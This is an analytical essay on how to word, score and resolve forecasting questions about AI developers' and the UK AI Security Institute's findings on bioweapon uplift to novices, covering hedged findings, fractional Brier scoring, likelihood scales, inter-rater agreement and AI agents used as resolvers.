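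A closer match appeared in May 2025, a month before the deadline. Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire bioweapons and found that those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Anthropic's threshold for concern was fivefold, so it considered this result low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out ASL-3. The threshold is puzzling because people without the model scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, so the scale can't have ended at 100%. A resolver would have had to decide whether a 2.53-fold increase meant "far easier" without knowing clearly what the scores measured or whether the better plans were workable.

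For ambiguous cases, the creator promised to consult two named people, Jeff Kaufman and Jasper Götting, and go with the majority. Naming them in advance is better than settling a dispute alone, particularly for someone who works in the field. But with three people choosing among yes, no and N/A, each option can get one vote, leaving no majority. Traders, who at one point put the chance of yes at 63%, also could not learn how the panel understood "far easier" until it had decided.

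### Which clauses fail

In most of these questions, the trouble can be traced to a few words in the criteria.

| Subject of the question | Clause | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CBRN score | "pre-mitigation score", "CBRN" | vanished category, then a precautionary classification |
| Release of any ASL-3 model | "be dangerously ASL-3" | precautionary classification |
| Anthropic's first route to ASL-3 | "found it to qualify" | precautionary classification |
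| Statement by a listed body | "materially lowered barriers" | undefined verb phrase |
| New regulation citing non-experts | "as justification" | precaution counted as evidence of uplift |
| Access to pandemic agents | "far easier", "little change" | undefined comparison, with a gap in the middle |
| Significant CBRN risk | "go by their reporting" | missing rule for silence |

Some question writers have guarded against changes in definitions. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses OpenAI's definitions as they stood on December 19, 2023, so the new framework did not invalidate the question. But OpenAI no longer issues ratings under those definitions, so the creator has to judge the models personally. The creator will name a winner only with at least 90% confidence, which the phrase "on the cusp" would hardly support.

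Manifold's question *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* resolves N/A after a year if Anthropic announces a policy that would prevent it from disclosing the answer. The question about misuse and autonomy has a similar rule with a six-month wait. Both rules depend on an announcement, so neither covers a company that stops reporting without announcing it, or one that keeps publishing reports that leave the matter undetermined.

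FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* explicitly covers precautionary safeguards. It resolves yes if, by May 21, 2027, Anthropic either formally states that a model crosses one of its next thresholds or activates the equivalent safeguards. A similar question about ASL-3 would clearly have resolved yes after the Opus 4 announcement.

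In November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined it met the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. The rule does not clearly cover this kind of statement. Anthropic based its determination on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on what its current models had been observed to do. FutureSearch thinks the filing does not settle the question on its own, which seems right, because the criteria require a model to cross the threshold. A resolver who read only that Anthropic met the threshold could easily have resolved the question as yes.

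## Should a hedged finding count as yes, no, neither or a fraction?

When Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, most of the affected question writers on Manifold had to decide how to count this hedged finding after they had seen it. A writer who decides in advance can count a hedged finding as yes, count it as no, annul the question, or settle the question at a value between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), which is called fractional resolution. The choice changes the probability that forecasters should enter, even if their view of the developer and its model stays the same.

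### Four rules, four forecasts

Suppose a forecasting question is whether a developer will report that its new model provides uplift to novices. A forecaster assigns a probability of 20% to a clear yes, 40% to a hedged finding such as "may provide uplift", and 40% to a clear no.

| Rule for a hedged finding | Calculation | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| counts as yes | 20% + 40% | 60% |
| counts as no | 20% | 20% |
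| annuls the question | 20% / (20% + 40%) | 33% |
| resolves at one half | 20% + ½ × 40% | 40% |

The first two forecasts are each the chance that the question resolves yes. Under annulment, only clear findings affect the forecaster's score, so her best forecast is the chance that a clear finding is a yes, which is 20/60, or about 33%. Under the last rule, her best forecast is the average value at which the question will settle. With a 20% chance of 1, a 40% chance of one half and a 40% chance of 0, that average is 0.4, or 40%.

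The same calculations work for any other forecaster. If a is the chance of a clear yes and h is the chance of a hedge, the best forecast is a + h when a hedge counts as yes, a when it counts as no, a / (1 − h) when it counts as neither, and a + hv when it counts as a fraction v.

A forecast is easiest to interpret when hedges count as either yes or no. The 60% under the first rule is the chance of anything other than a clear no, and the 20% under the second is the chance of a clear yes. But each rule groups hedges with one of the clear findings. If developers nearly always hedge, so that the chance of a hedge is 90%, the question is almost certain to resolve yes under the first rule and no under the second, and a reader learns little about the model from either forecast.

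The difference between the two forecasts equals the probability the forecaster gives to a hedged finding. A platform that asked the question both ways could therefore work out all three of her probabilities, though this would take more of her time. None of the four forecasts is enough on its own to work out all three.

### How to score a fraction

The Brier score can also be used when a question resolves to a fraction. If p is the forecast and q is the value to which the question resolves, the score is (p − q)², and lower is better. A forecaster who entered 40% would score (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01 if the question resolved to one half.

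For ordinary yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by entering the probability she believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives it as a standard example. Fractions preserve this property, except that the best forecast is now the expected value of q. Call that expected value m. Expanding the square gives an expected score of

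p² − 2pm + (average of q²).

Adding and subtracting m² turns this into

(p − m)² + (average of q² − m²).

The first bracket is zero when p equals m and positive otherwise. The second is the variance of the resolved value q, which the forecaster can't change, so m is the best forecast.

In the example, m is 0.4 and the average of q² is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3. The variance is 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14, which is the expected score of a 40% forecast. A forecast of 20% or 60% would have an expected score of 0.18. If q can only be 0 or 1, the variance is m(1 − m), which *U-Calibration* (2023) gives as the expected penalty of an honest forecast.

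The logarithmic score, another common rule, has the same property. When a question resolves to a fraction q, the penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty is −m ln p − (1 − m) ln(1 − p), because the penalty is linear in q, whose average is m. Its slope with respect to p is −m/p + (1 − m)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below m, zero at m and positive above it, so m is again the best forecast.

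Some scoring rules don't have this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute score, the distance between forecast and outcome, as an example of an improper rule. In the example, a forecast of 40% is 0.32 from the resolved value on average, but a forecast of 50% is only 0.30 away. A platform that used this score would reward the forecaster for entering 50% when the expected value is 40%.

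There is also more than one reasonable way to apply the Brier score to a question that resolves at a fraction. The simplest is to square the difference between the forecast p and the resolution q. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* instead averages the scores the forecast would get for yes and for no, weighted by q and 1 − q. If a question resolves at one half, a 40% forecast scores 0.01 under the first method and 0.26 under the second, the average of 0.36 and 0.16. The second score is always higher by q(1 − q), which doesn't depend on the forecast, so the same forecast is best under both. The choice matters when a platform averages scores across questions. Under (p − q)², someone who always answers 50% gets a perfect 0 when a question resolves at one half and 0.25 when it resolves yes or no, so she could look skilled just by choosing topics on which experts hedge. Comparing forecasters only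 on the same questions avoids this.

### What is "likely" worth?

Counting a hedged finding as one half is arbitrary, but a likelihood scale can supply a better value. Suppose a question resolves at the probability an American intelligence agency assigns to an event, and the agency calls the event "likely", which means 55–80% under Directive 203. The score of a 60% forecast then depends on which point in that range the resolver uses. The table's last column adds a rival forecast of 75%.

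| Value used for "likely" | Score of a 60% forecast | Score of a 75% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (bottom) | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| 67.5% (middle) | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 80% (top) | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |

The 60% forecast scores sixteen times as badly if the question resolves at the top of the range as it does if the question resolves at the bottom. If it resolves at the midpoint, the two forecasters tie, although one may have been much closer to the agency's actual estimate.

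The midpoint is still a sensible default because it gives everyone a definite score that a resolver can't adjust to suit their own opinions. If the agency's estimates are spread evenly across the range, using the midpoint understates each forecaster's average penalty by the same amount, about 0.005, so it doesn't favor either of them. But the estimates may cluster around 75%, which is what ordinary readers take "likely" to mean, if analysts choose the word without consulting the table. The true penalties would then be about 0.0225 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second, but the midpoint would give them equal penalties.

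Using the midpoint also exaggerates small changes in an estimate near the boundary between neighboring terms. When the agency's estimate crosses 80%, the resolved value jumps from 67.5% to 87.5%, and the score of the 60% forecast worsens from about 0.006 to 0.076.

The midpoint is harder to justify on the IPCC's scale. For "likely", it is 83%, but the top of the range is mostly for teams that distrust their models, and a resolver would have to guess how much weight to give the top of the range.

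Forecasters could perhaps state ranges too, so that nobody would have to pretend to have a precise number in mind, but ranges are difficult to score. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* proves that no single-number score is strictly proper for forecasts made of a lower and an upper probability. A platform that asked for ranges would need a more complicated scoring method or would have to accept that some forecasters could score just as well by misreporting their ranges.

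### What annulment does to a forecast

Annulling the question when the developer hedges changes what the forecast means, although it looks like the most neutral rule because nobody gains or loses. The forecaster is now giving the probability of a yes, given that the finding is clear. In the example, the hedged finding adds nothing to the expected penalty, which is 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.4p² and is lowest when p is one third.

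Metaculus uses the same mechanism deliberately for conditional questions. It asks how likely one event is if another happens, and how likely it is if the other doesn't, then annuls the question whose condition turns out false. Forecasters and readers can see the condition on the page. A question that is annulled if the finding is hedged is also conditional, but its title usually doesn't mention the condition.

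The unstated condition matters little when hedges are rare, or when the reason for a hedge is unrelated to the answer. For example, if a laboratory lost its funding and could publish only preliminary results, the 33% would be a fair estimate of what the full results would have shown. In other cases such a figure can be very misleading, as these invented examples show.

| Clear yes | Hedged finding | Clear no | Forecast if hedges annul |
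|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| 9% | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, a reader who sees 90% will probably think the developer is about to report uplift, but the chance of that is only 9%.

The third row errs in the other direction and seems closer to how developers behave. They can easily give a clear negative for a weak model but tend to hedge about a strong one, so annulment removes the most worrying cases. If half of the models with hedged findings provide uplift and the clear findings are all correct, the chance that the model provides uplift is 5% + 30% = 35%, nearly three times the forecast of 12.5%.

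The last row describes a developer that never reports a clear no. The question can then only resolve yes or be annulled, so forecasters should enter 100% however unlikely a clear yes is. Metaculus warns against questions that can't realistically resolve to one of the answers, because they bias the forecasts and create bad incentives. A writer who plans to annul the question if the finding is hedged should check that the source has published both clear yes and clear no findings.

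Also asking forecasters whether the finding will be hedged would remove much of the confusion. A reader who knew that the chance of a hedge was 40% could multiply the 33% forecast by the remaining 60% to get the 20% chance of a clear yes. Annulment also reduces the reward for careful work, because with a 40% chance of annulment, correcting a bad forecast improves the expected score by only 60% as much as it otherwise would.

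### Rewarding the experts' belief

Taking a fraction from an expert's statement creates a different problem, because it rewards people for predicting what the expert believes, even if the expert is wrong. Suppose a biologist has good private reasons to think there is a 90% chance that a model helps novices, but she expects an agency to call this "unlikely". Her best forecast is then 32.5%, the midpoint of "unlikely" in Directive 203. If she entered 90%, she would score about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she could get by answering 50% on any question that resolves yes or no.

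This is not a problem for a question about a statement, because forecasters are supposed to predict the agency's opinion. It is a problem for a question about the world, but rules without fractions have it too. For example, if the question resolved no on "unlikely", the biologist should forecast close to zero.

If the experts are well calibrated, fractions can be a good substitute for actual outcomes, because the average resolved value then equals the frequency of the events. A forecaster who knows nothing the experts don't would enter the same number whether questions resolved to fractions or to outcomes. Fractions would also make her score depend less on luck, because a 70% event that didn't happen wouldn't count against her.

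This defense is weakest for forecasters with better information than the experts, whose opinions are probably the most useful. It also depends on the experts being calibrated, which intelligence analysts have shown for political events but nobody has demonstrated for AI risk. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, a study of intelligence reports and a prediction market, gives some reason for caution. Reading the reports did not make analysts more accurate on average. When analysts changed their probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to move towards the right answer. A platform that settled questions by those reports would have penalized them for these changes.

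### Finding a number for "may"

Unlike "likely", "may" has no published range, and the value a question writer picks for it directly affects the forecasts. In the example, the forecaster's beliefs stay the same, but her best forecast is 28% if a hedge resolves at 0.2, 40% if it resolves at 0.5 and 52% if it resolves at 0.8.

A question writer can declare in advance that hedged findings resolve at one half, as a scoring convention rather than an estimate. This is fair to forecasters, who can take the rule into account, but it makes their forecasts hard for anyone else to use. A forecast of 40% could mean a 40% chance of a clear yes and no chance of a hedge, or no chance of a clear yes and an 80% chance of a hedge.

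A more ambitious approach is to ask readers what the author meant. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a procedure for this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They wanted to check published political forecasts, such as the intelligence company Stratfor's statement that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts. Without a number, nobody can say how wrong that forecast was. They also suspected that forecasters would later remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

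The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers extracted every unconditional forecast from a document and kept its wording, however vague.
2. Several experienced readers each wrote down the probability that the document conveyed, setting aside their own opinions. They could decline to answer. The researchers averaged the answers.
3. Other people, who had seen neither the document nor these probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.
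4. The researchers compared the averages with the judgments, using the usual measures of accuracy.

A forecasting platform would need only the second step. It would name a panel of readers in advance, give them the safety report when it appeared, and resolve the question at the average of their answers.

Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 237 forecasts from 14 documents by Stratfor, the publisher Jane's and the US intelligence agencies. Three people read all the forecasts, and at least two of them gave a probability for all but one. Their answers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. But some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others. The highest average was 71% and the lowest was 62%, so the choice of panel would affect the outcome.

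An average can also conceal disagreement. According to one American estimate, Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's haven in northern Iraq. From this, the three readers put the probability that Turkey would succeed at 70%, 30% and 50%. The average of 50% matches only one reader's answer. For a statement about Syria in the same document, they gave 90%, 95% and 70%, and the average of 85% is much more informative. A platform that used this method should publish the individual answers and limit how far apart they can be.

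Judging the outcomes was also difficult, in some ways more so than inferring what the author meant. When two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time, and 50 of the 237 forecasts ended up with no outcome.

The readers assessed 11 of the documents years later, so knowing how events turned out could have influenced them. Lehner and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared those documents with three that the readers had assessed at the start of the forecast period. Members of a panel reading a new safety report could instead be influenced by their own strong views about AI or by knowing which answer the forecasters favor. People who haven't seen the forecasts would be better panelists.

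The method seems reasonable for phrases like "fair chance" or "not likely", where the author apparently had odds in mind but didn't state them. It is much less convincing for "may". Most of the forecasts in the study leaned clearly one way, with averages between 70% and 90%, whereas readers who see "may" tend to answer about 40% or 50% whatever the author believed. Averaging more readers would only measure that habit more precisely. The option to decline is therefore important. If most of a panel says that the text conveys no probability, the platform has no basis for a fraction and should use one of the other three rules.

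### Which platforms allow fractions?

Yes-or-no questions on Metaculus can resolve only as yes, no, ambiguous or annulled, not as a fraction. Numerical questions resolve to a value, so a writer could instead ask what probability the agency will give. The criteria would still need a rule for turning "likely" into a number.

Manifold has offered question creators the most freedom. According to an undated version of its documentation, they can resolve a question at any percentage. If a question resolves at 30%, 100 yes shares pay 30 units of play money and 100 no shares pay 70.

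On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money, and a winning contract normally pays $1.

| Platform | Can a yes-or-no question settle at a fraction? | What determines the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | no | – |
| Manifold | yes, according to undated documentation | the question's creator |
| Kalshi | yes, mainly when the outcome can't be determined | the last traded price, or a committee |
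| Polymarket | yes, except in groups where exactly one answer must win | the market's rules |

According to Polymarket's current documentation, a two-sided market can end in a split payout. Each market's rules explain how to handle ambiguous situations, and a vote decides outcomes that traders repeatedly dispute. For example, under Polymarket's *Sports Contract Rules*, if a game that should have a winner ends in a tie, each side receives 50 cents, which is not an estimate of which team was better.

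In November 2024, Kalshi added a general rule that it would allocate payouts fairly if it couldn't determine an outcome, as it told its regulator in *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024). Under its rulebook, Kalshi may base payouts on the last traded price. If that price seems unfair or doesn't exist, a committee decides.

The rule had a prominent test in February 2026, after traders bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" in the Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared and danced, but it was unclear whether she sang. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, reports that Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous and paid 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Polymarket initially resolved a similar contract as yes, and some traders disputed that. One Kalshi trader who had bet on yes complained to the regulator and asked for $3,700.

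Kalshi's 26 cents came from traders who were partly guessing how Kalshi would rule, so it is weak evidence of whether she performed. A last-price rule for hedged findings would be similarly circular. If p is the price just before a report appears, a contract in the example is worth 0.2 + 0.4p, because a hedged finding pays p. The fair price equals this value when p is one third. That is also the best forecast under annulment, so it has the same unstated condition. Unlike annulment, though, the last-price rule lets a trader who bought at 10 cents keep her profit. If traders become certain that the finding will be hedged, the equation reduces to p = p, so any price is fair.

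## How can a question fix in advance which wording leads to which outcome?

Before anyone makes a forecast, a question writer can decide which phrases will count. For example, a question about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government organization that tests leading AI models, could be titled "Will AISI report by December 31, 2027, that a general-purpose AI model probably gives novices meaningful help towards making biological weapons?" The words "report", "probably", "novices", "meaningful" and "towards" each need a rule. Several of the Manifold questions about ASL-3 ran into trouble because they lacked one such rule.

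### Choosing the statement and the source

The writer first decides whether to ask about AISI's statement or about the model itself. Most readers care more about the model, but a resolver can't run a laboratory trial, so this question is about the statement. The criteria have to make that explicit, because Metaculus assumes that a question tracks the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise. Metaculus will also replace a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent one, unless the question forbids it. A sentence such as "This question tracks publications by AISI, regardless of publications by other sources" deals with both problems. Asking about a statement also avoids a question that resolves on an attack, and Metaculus discourages questions that would give someone a reason to do harm.

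The question writer next has to decide which documents count. AISI publishes reports, blog posts, research papers and joint assessments with foreign counterparts, and AI companies describe its tests in their own safety reports. The example question counts anything that AISI publishes on its website under its own name, alone or jointly, after the question opens. It excludes interviews, news coverage and companies' accounts of AISI's work. It still applies if AISI is renamed, since the institute has changed its name once already.

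The criteria should exclude the AI Biosecurity Lab by name. The British government announced the lab in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it, mostly in free use of their models, and it will start by detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. If AISI stopped publishing on biology, a forecaster could argue that the lab had taken over its role, even though the lab is a poor substitute for a government tester.

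The writer then has to define the subject of the statement narrowly enough that AISI hasn't already made such a statement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI wrote that AI models' skill at troubleshooting experiments translates into "meaningful real-world assistance". Its evidence was that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on laboratory work) when they have a language model. If the question asked only about meaningful help with biology, a resolver could reasonably conclude that AISI had answered it before it opened. The example question therefore requires the passage itself to link the help to biological weapons or deliberate biological harm. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cares about. Reading the source's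 past publications is an easy way to find such problems.

AISI uses "novices", "non-experts" and "people without a scientific background" in the same report, so the question accepts all three terms. It also counts tests of models with their safeguards switched off, because AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models that way. It requires a finding about an existing model, not a forecast about future ones, and it excludes specialized models, such as those that design proteins.

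### Setting a probability and a size

AISI's findings on chemistry and biology in the Trends Report use no likelihood scale. If a later AISI document prints or cites a scale, the resolver uses that one. Otherwise the resolver uses the UK's Probability Yardstick, a natural default for a British government body. This default is only a convention, since AISI may never consult the yardstick. The question should therefore be written so that its outcome doesn't depend on the yardstick's exact ranges.

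A question fixes which wording leads to which outcome mainly by setting a probability threshold. The example question sets it at more than 50%, which fits the "probably" in its title. A term counts only if its whole range is above the threshold, and a figure from AISI overrides any word beside it. The table below applies this rule to the sentence "It is [term] that the model gives novices meaningful help", with four possible thresholds. The first answer in each cell uses the American ranges in Directive 203, and the second uses the IPCC's.

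| Term | At least 15% | More than 50% | At least 60% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| "likely" | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| "unlikely" | yes / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |

The choice of scale changes three outcomes, none of them at the 50% threshold. "Very likely" passes a 90% threshold and "likely" passes a 60% threshold only on the IPCC's scale, where both ranges start higher. "Unlikely" passes a 15% threshold only on the American scale, because the IPCC's range goes down to zero. The British yardstick produces the same outcomes as the American scale in every case, with "highly likely" in place of "very likely".

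An official responsible for preventing attacks might well care about a 15% chance. But how a question with that threshold resolves depends on what "unlikely" means, which varies between scales and between readers. A question writer who wants a low threshold should either ask whether AISI will publish a number or accept that the choice of scale will often decide the outcome.

The size of the uplift needs its own threshold, because a source can be nearly certain of a trivial effect. In the example question, help is meaningful if novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as novices with conventional tools, or if AISI calls the help "meaningful", "substantial", "significant" or "major". A finding that the model let novices do something they had failed to do without it also counts. Other descriptions, including plain "uplift", don't count unless AISI defines them. If AISI publishes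 a ratio, the ratio overrides the adjective, and it counts only if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1.

A resolver can still mistake a published ratio of odds for a ratio of success rates. In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that non-experts who used leading AI models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7. If p is the success rate without AI and R is the ratio of the odds, the ratio of the success rates is R / (1 − p + pR).

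| Success rate without AI | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The same result is therefore more than a twofold improvement if fewer than about 36% of people succeed without AI, and less than twofold if more do. AISI gave a confidence interval for the odds (2.8 to 7.9) but no success rates alongside it. Under the example question, the resolver uses only ratios of success rates, and falls back on AISI's adjectives if AISI reports only odds. AISI also called these odds "significantly higher", which probably refers to a statistical test, so the fine print should state that "significant" counts only when it describes size.

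### Sorting the hedges

The next table gives the outcome for each kind of wording, provided the statement has already passed the tests for source, subject and size.

| What AISI writes | Does it count towards yes? |
|---|---|
| a probability above 50% | yes |
| a plain statement, or a test result reported without a hedge | yes |
| "likely", "probably", "more likely than not" or anything stronger | yes |
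| "high confidence", with no likelihood term | yes |
| "moderate" or "low confidence", with no likelihood term | no |
| "realistic possibility", "even chance", "unlikely" or anything weaker | no |
| "may", "might", "could" or "possible" | no |
| "cannot rule out" or "cannot exclude" | no |
| "treated as" or "as a precaution" | no |
| "no evidence that" | no |

The word "may", rule-out findings and precautionary classifications don't count because an author can use any of them without concluding that the model helps anyone. The UK government warns its intelligence analysts against wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which implies a judgment without making clear what it is.

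The rows on confidence were the hardest to settle. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", which suggests that a resolver should ignore it. That works when AISI also states a likelihood. But when the confidence level is the only qualifier, ignoring it would turn "we have low confidence that the model gives novices meaningful help" into a plain statement that it does. The example question therefore treats high confidence as equivalent to a plain statement and anything lower as insufficient. This is a compromise, and a writer could defend a stricter rule that always requires a likelihood term.

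If a sentence contains two hedges and one of them is a likelihood term, the question resolves on that term. "It is likely that the model could help novices" counts, because "could" here describes an ability and "likely" gives the odds that the model has it. Adding "we believe" or "we assess" does not change the outcome, as Kent recommended.

### Silence, conflicts and revisions

AISI may publish nothing relevant before the deadline. Its list of blog posts up to October 26, 2026, includes only two from that year about biology, neither about novices, and no second Trends Report. If AISI publishes nothing relevant, the example question resolves no, because annulment would turn it into a conditional question. But the writer should warn readers that a lack of publications doesn't show that AI is safe, since AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

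When two passages in one document conflict, the more detailed discussion of novices and biological weapons takes precedence over a summary. If both are equally detailed, the question is annulled unless another AISI publication settles it. If one document states the finding definitely and another is cautious, the definite one still counts, because the question is only whether AISI will report the finding at least once.

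The question needs a cut-off for revisions. The resolver uses the text as it stands seven days after publication and saves a copy, which gives AISI time to correct a slip but prevents a rewrite a year later from reopening the question. Forecasters are predicting what AISI publishes, so a change of mind in 2029 would not alter the resolution. Metaculus allows questions to resolve a second time when better information arrives, but that suits questions about facts such as an election result.

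AISI might also start sorting models into danger levels, or rename the levels it has. The resolver then applies both thresholds to the level's definition, not its name. "The model has reached Level 2" would count if AISI defined Level 2 as giving novices substantial help in making biological weapons. It would not count if a model could also reach Level 2 by helping experts, as OpenAI's old High rating allowed, unless AISI said this model had reached it by helping novices.

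### Eight sentences

All eight of these invented sentences concern novices who are trying to make a biological weapon.

| | AISI writes | Above 50%? | Meaningful help? | Resolves yes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The model has enabled novices to complete steps they failed without it." | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | "The model likely gives novices meaningful help." | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | "The model likely provides limited uplift." | yes | no | no |
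| 4 | "We have moderate confidence that it provides uplift." | not stated | not stated | no |
| 5 | "The model may provide significant uplift." | not stated | yes | no |
| 6 | "We cannot rule out meaningful help." | not stated | yes | no |
| 7 | "As a precaution, we are treating the model as able to give meaningful help." | not stated | yes | no |
| 8 | "We found no evidence that the model gives meaningful help." | not stated | yes | no |

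A "no" in the last column means the sentence doesn't settle the question, which stays open until the deadline in case AISI publishes something stronger.

Sentence 1 counts even if AISI's trial had only ten participants, because the question is about what AISI reported. The strength of the evidence would matter if the question were about whether the finding is true.

Sentence 3 shows why the two thresholds have to be separate. A resolver who looked only for "likely" and "uplift" would answer yes. On the yardstick, "likely" means at least 55%, so if limited uplift is likely, all other possibilities together, including no uplift, have at most a 45% chance. The chance of meaningful uplift is therefore below 50%, so the correct answer is no.

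Sentence 4 fails because it doesn't say how large the uplift is, but it would fail even if AISI had written "meaningful uplift", because its only qualifier is moderate confidence. Now suppose AISI follows the American practice of using two sentences: "The model likely provides meaningful uplift. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate." This version resolves yes, even though AISI might believe exactly the same thing in both cases. The resolver can only go by what AISI wrote, and only the two-sentence version states the probability of uplift.

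Sentence 8 gets the same outcome as sentence 5, although only one of them is fairly reassuring. A single yes-or-no question can't preserve that difference.

### Testing the rules before launch

A writer who has spent hours on a set of rules is a bad judge of whether the rules are clear. A better test is to have two people who didn't help write the rules use them to classify the same past statements independently.

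Real statements tend to be messier than invented ones. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the international scientific assessment, reports that tests by AI companies "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The table shows the outcome the mapping assigns to this statement and three others, ignoring their dates.

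| Statement | Result | Where readers might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol for recovering a virus | no | Is a virus protocol a step towards a weapon? Is "significantly" about size? |
| AISI: barriers that limit risky research to specialists "are eroding" | no | There is no hedge, but does "eroding" imply a size? |
| Cabinet Office: AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity" | no | Is "could" an ability or a possibility? |
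| AAP: tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices | no | Does a source's summary of other people's tests count as its own finding? |

All four results are no, so this sample would be a poor test on its own. Two readers who answered no to everything would agree perfectly without having read the rules. The writer also needs some statements that should count, taken from other subjects if necessary. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre's "almost certainly" judgment about less-skilled attackers passes both thresholds if the readers ignore that it concerns hacking. Some of the statements should still be about mass casualties, because Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how severe the outcome is.

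Cohen's kappa measures how much more two people agree than they would by chance. Suppose the readers classify 50 statements as follows.

| | Second reader: counts | Second reader: doesn't count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: counts | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| First reader: doesn't count | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 50 |

They agree on 12 + 32 = 44 statements, or 88%. The first reader says "counts" 32% of the time and the second 28%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both say "counts" for 0.32 × 0.28 = 9% of statements and both say "doesn't count" for 0.68 × 0.72 = 49%, so chance alone would give about 58% agreement. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

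(0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.71.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when few statements count. Suppose both readers count one statement, each counts three more that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 43. They still agree 88% of the time, but they would now agree 85% of the time by chance alone, so kappa falls to 0.18. They disagree about six of the seven statements that could settle the question.

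Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 50 statements, a value of 0.71 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so a writer shouldn't treat any one value as a pass mark. The six disagreements are more useful than the kappa value. If four of them involve "could", the rule for "could" needs rewriting and then testing on statements the readers haven't seen. Agreement doesn't prove that the rules are good, because two readers can consistently apply a badly chosen threshold.

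### Letting a program resolve the question

Language models could serve as extra readers in this test, and perhaps as the resolver later. The best evidence on how well they do comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), in which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents with web access to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

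A human forecaster then checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors. In two cases the agents had confused yes and no, and in the other two they had answered questions they should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 2% to 10%, which is good enough for many purposes. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question on average, close to the limit on effort that Metaculus sets for its administrators.

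The AISI question would probably be harder than average for such a system. Most of the 1,499 questions asked about fairly concrete events, such as whether measles cases would reach 2,000 or a country would receive eight fighter jets, and none of the twelve topic groups was about AI. The agents' weaknesses also match this question's difficulties:

- They struggled to extract specific values from long PDF documents, and the full version of AISI's Trends Report is a PDF.
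- They had trouble establishing that something had *not* happened when the news would not have covered it, which is what a no on this question requires.
- The Gemini agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, so they might have accepted a news story about AISI.
- The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled a single question.

Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may have fewer of these problems. The choice of model already made a clear difference in the study. On a question about what a government web page had shown during a certain period, Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, while Opus 4.5 found archived copies from the right dates in some runs. A question writer can help any resolver, human or AI, by linking to the page where AISI lists its publications and requiring the resolver to quote the decisive sentence and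 give its location.

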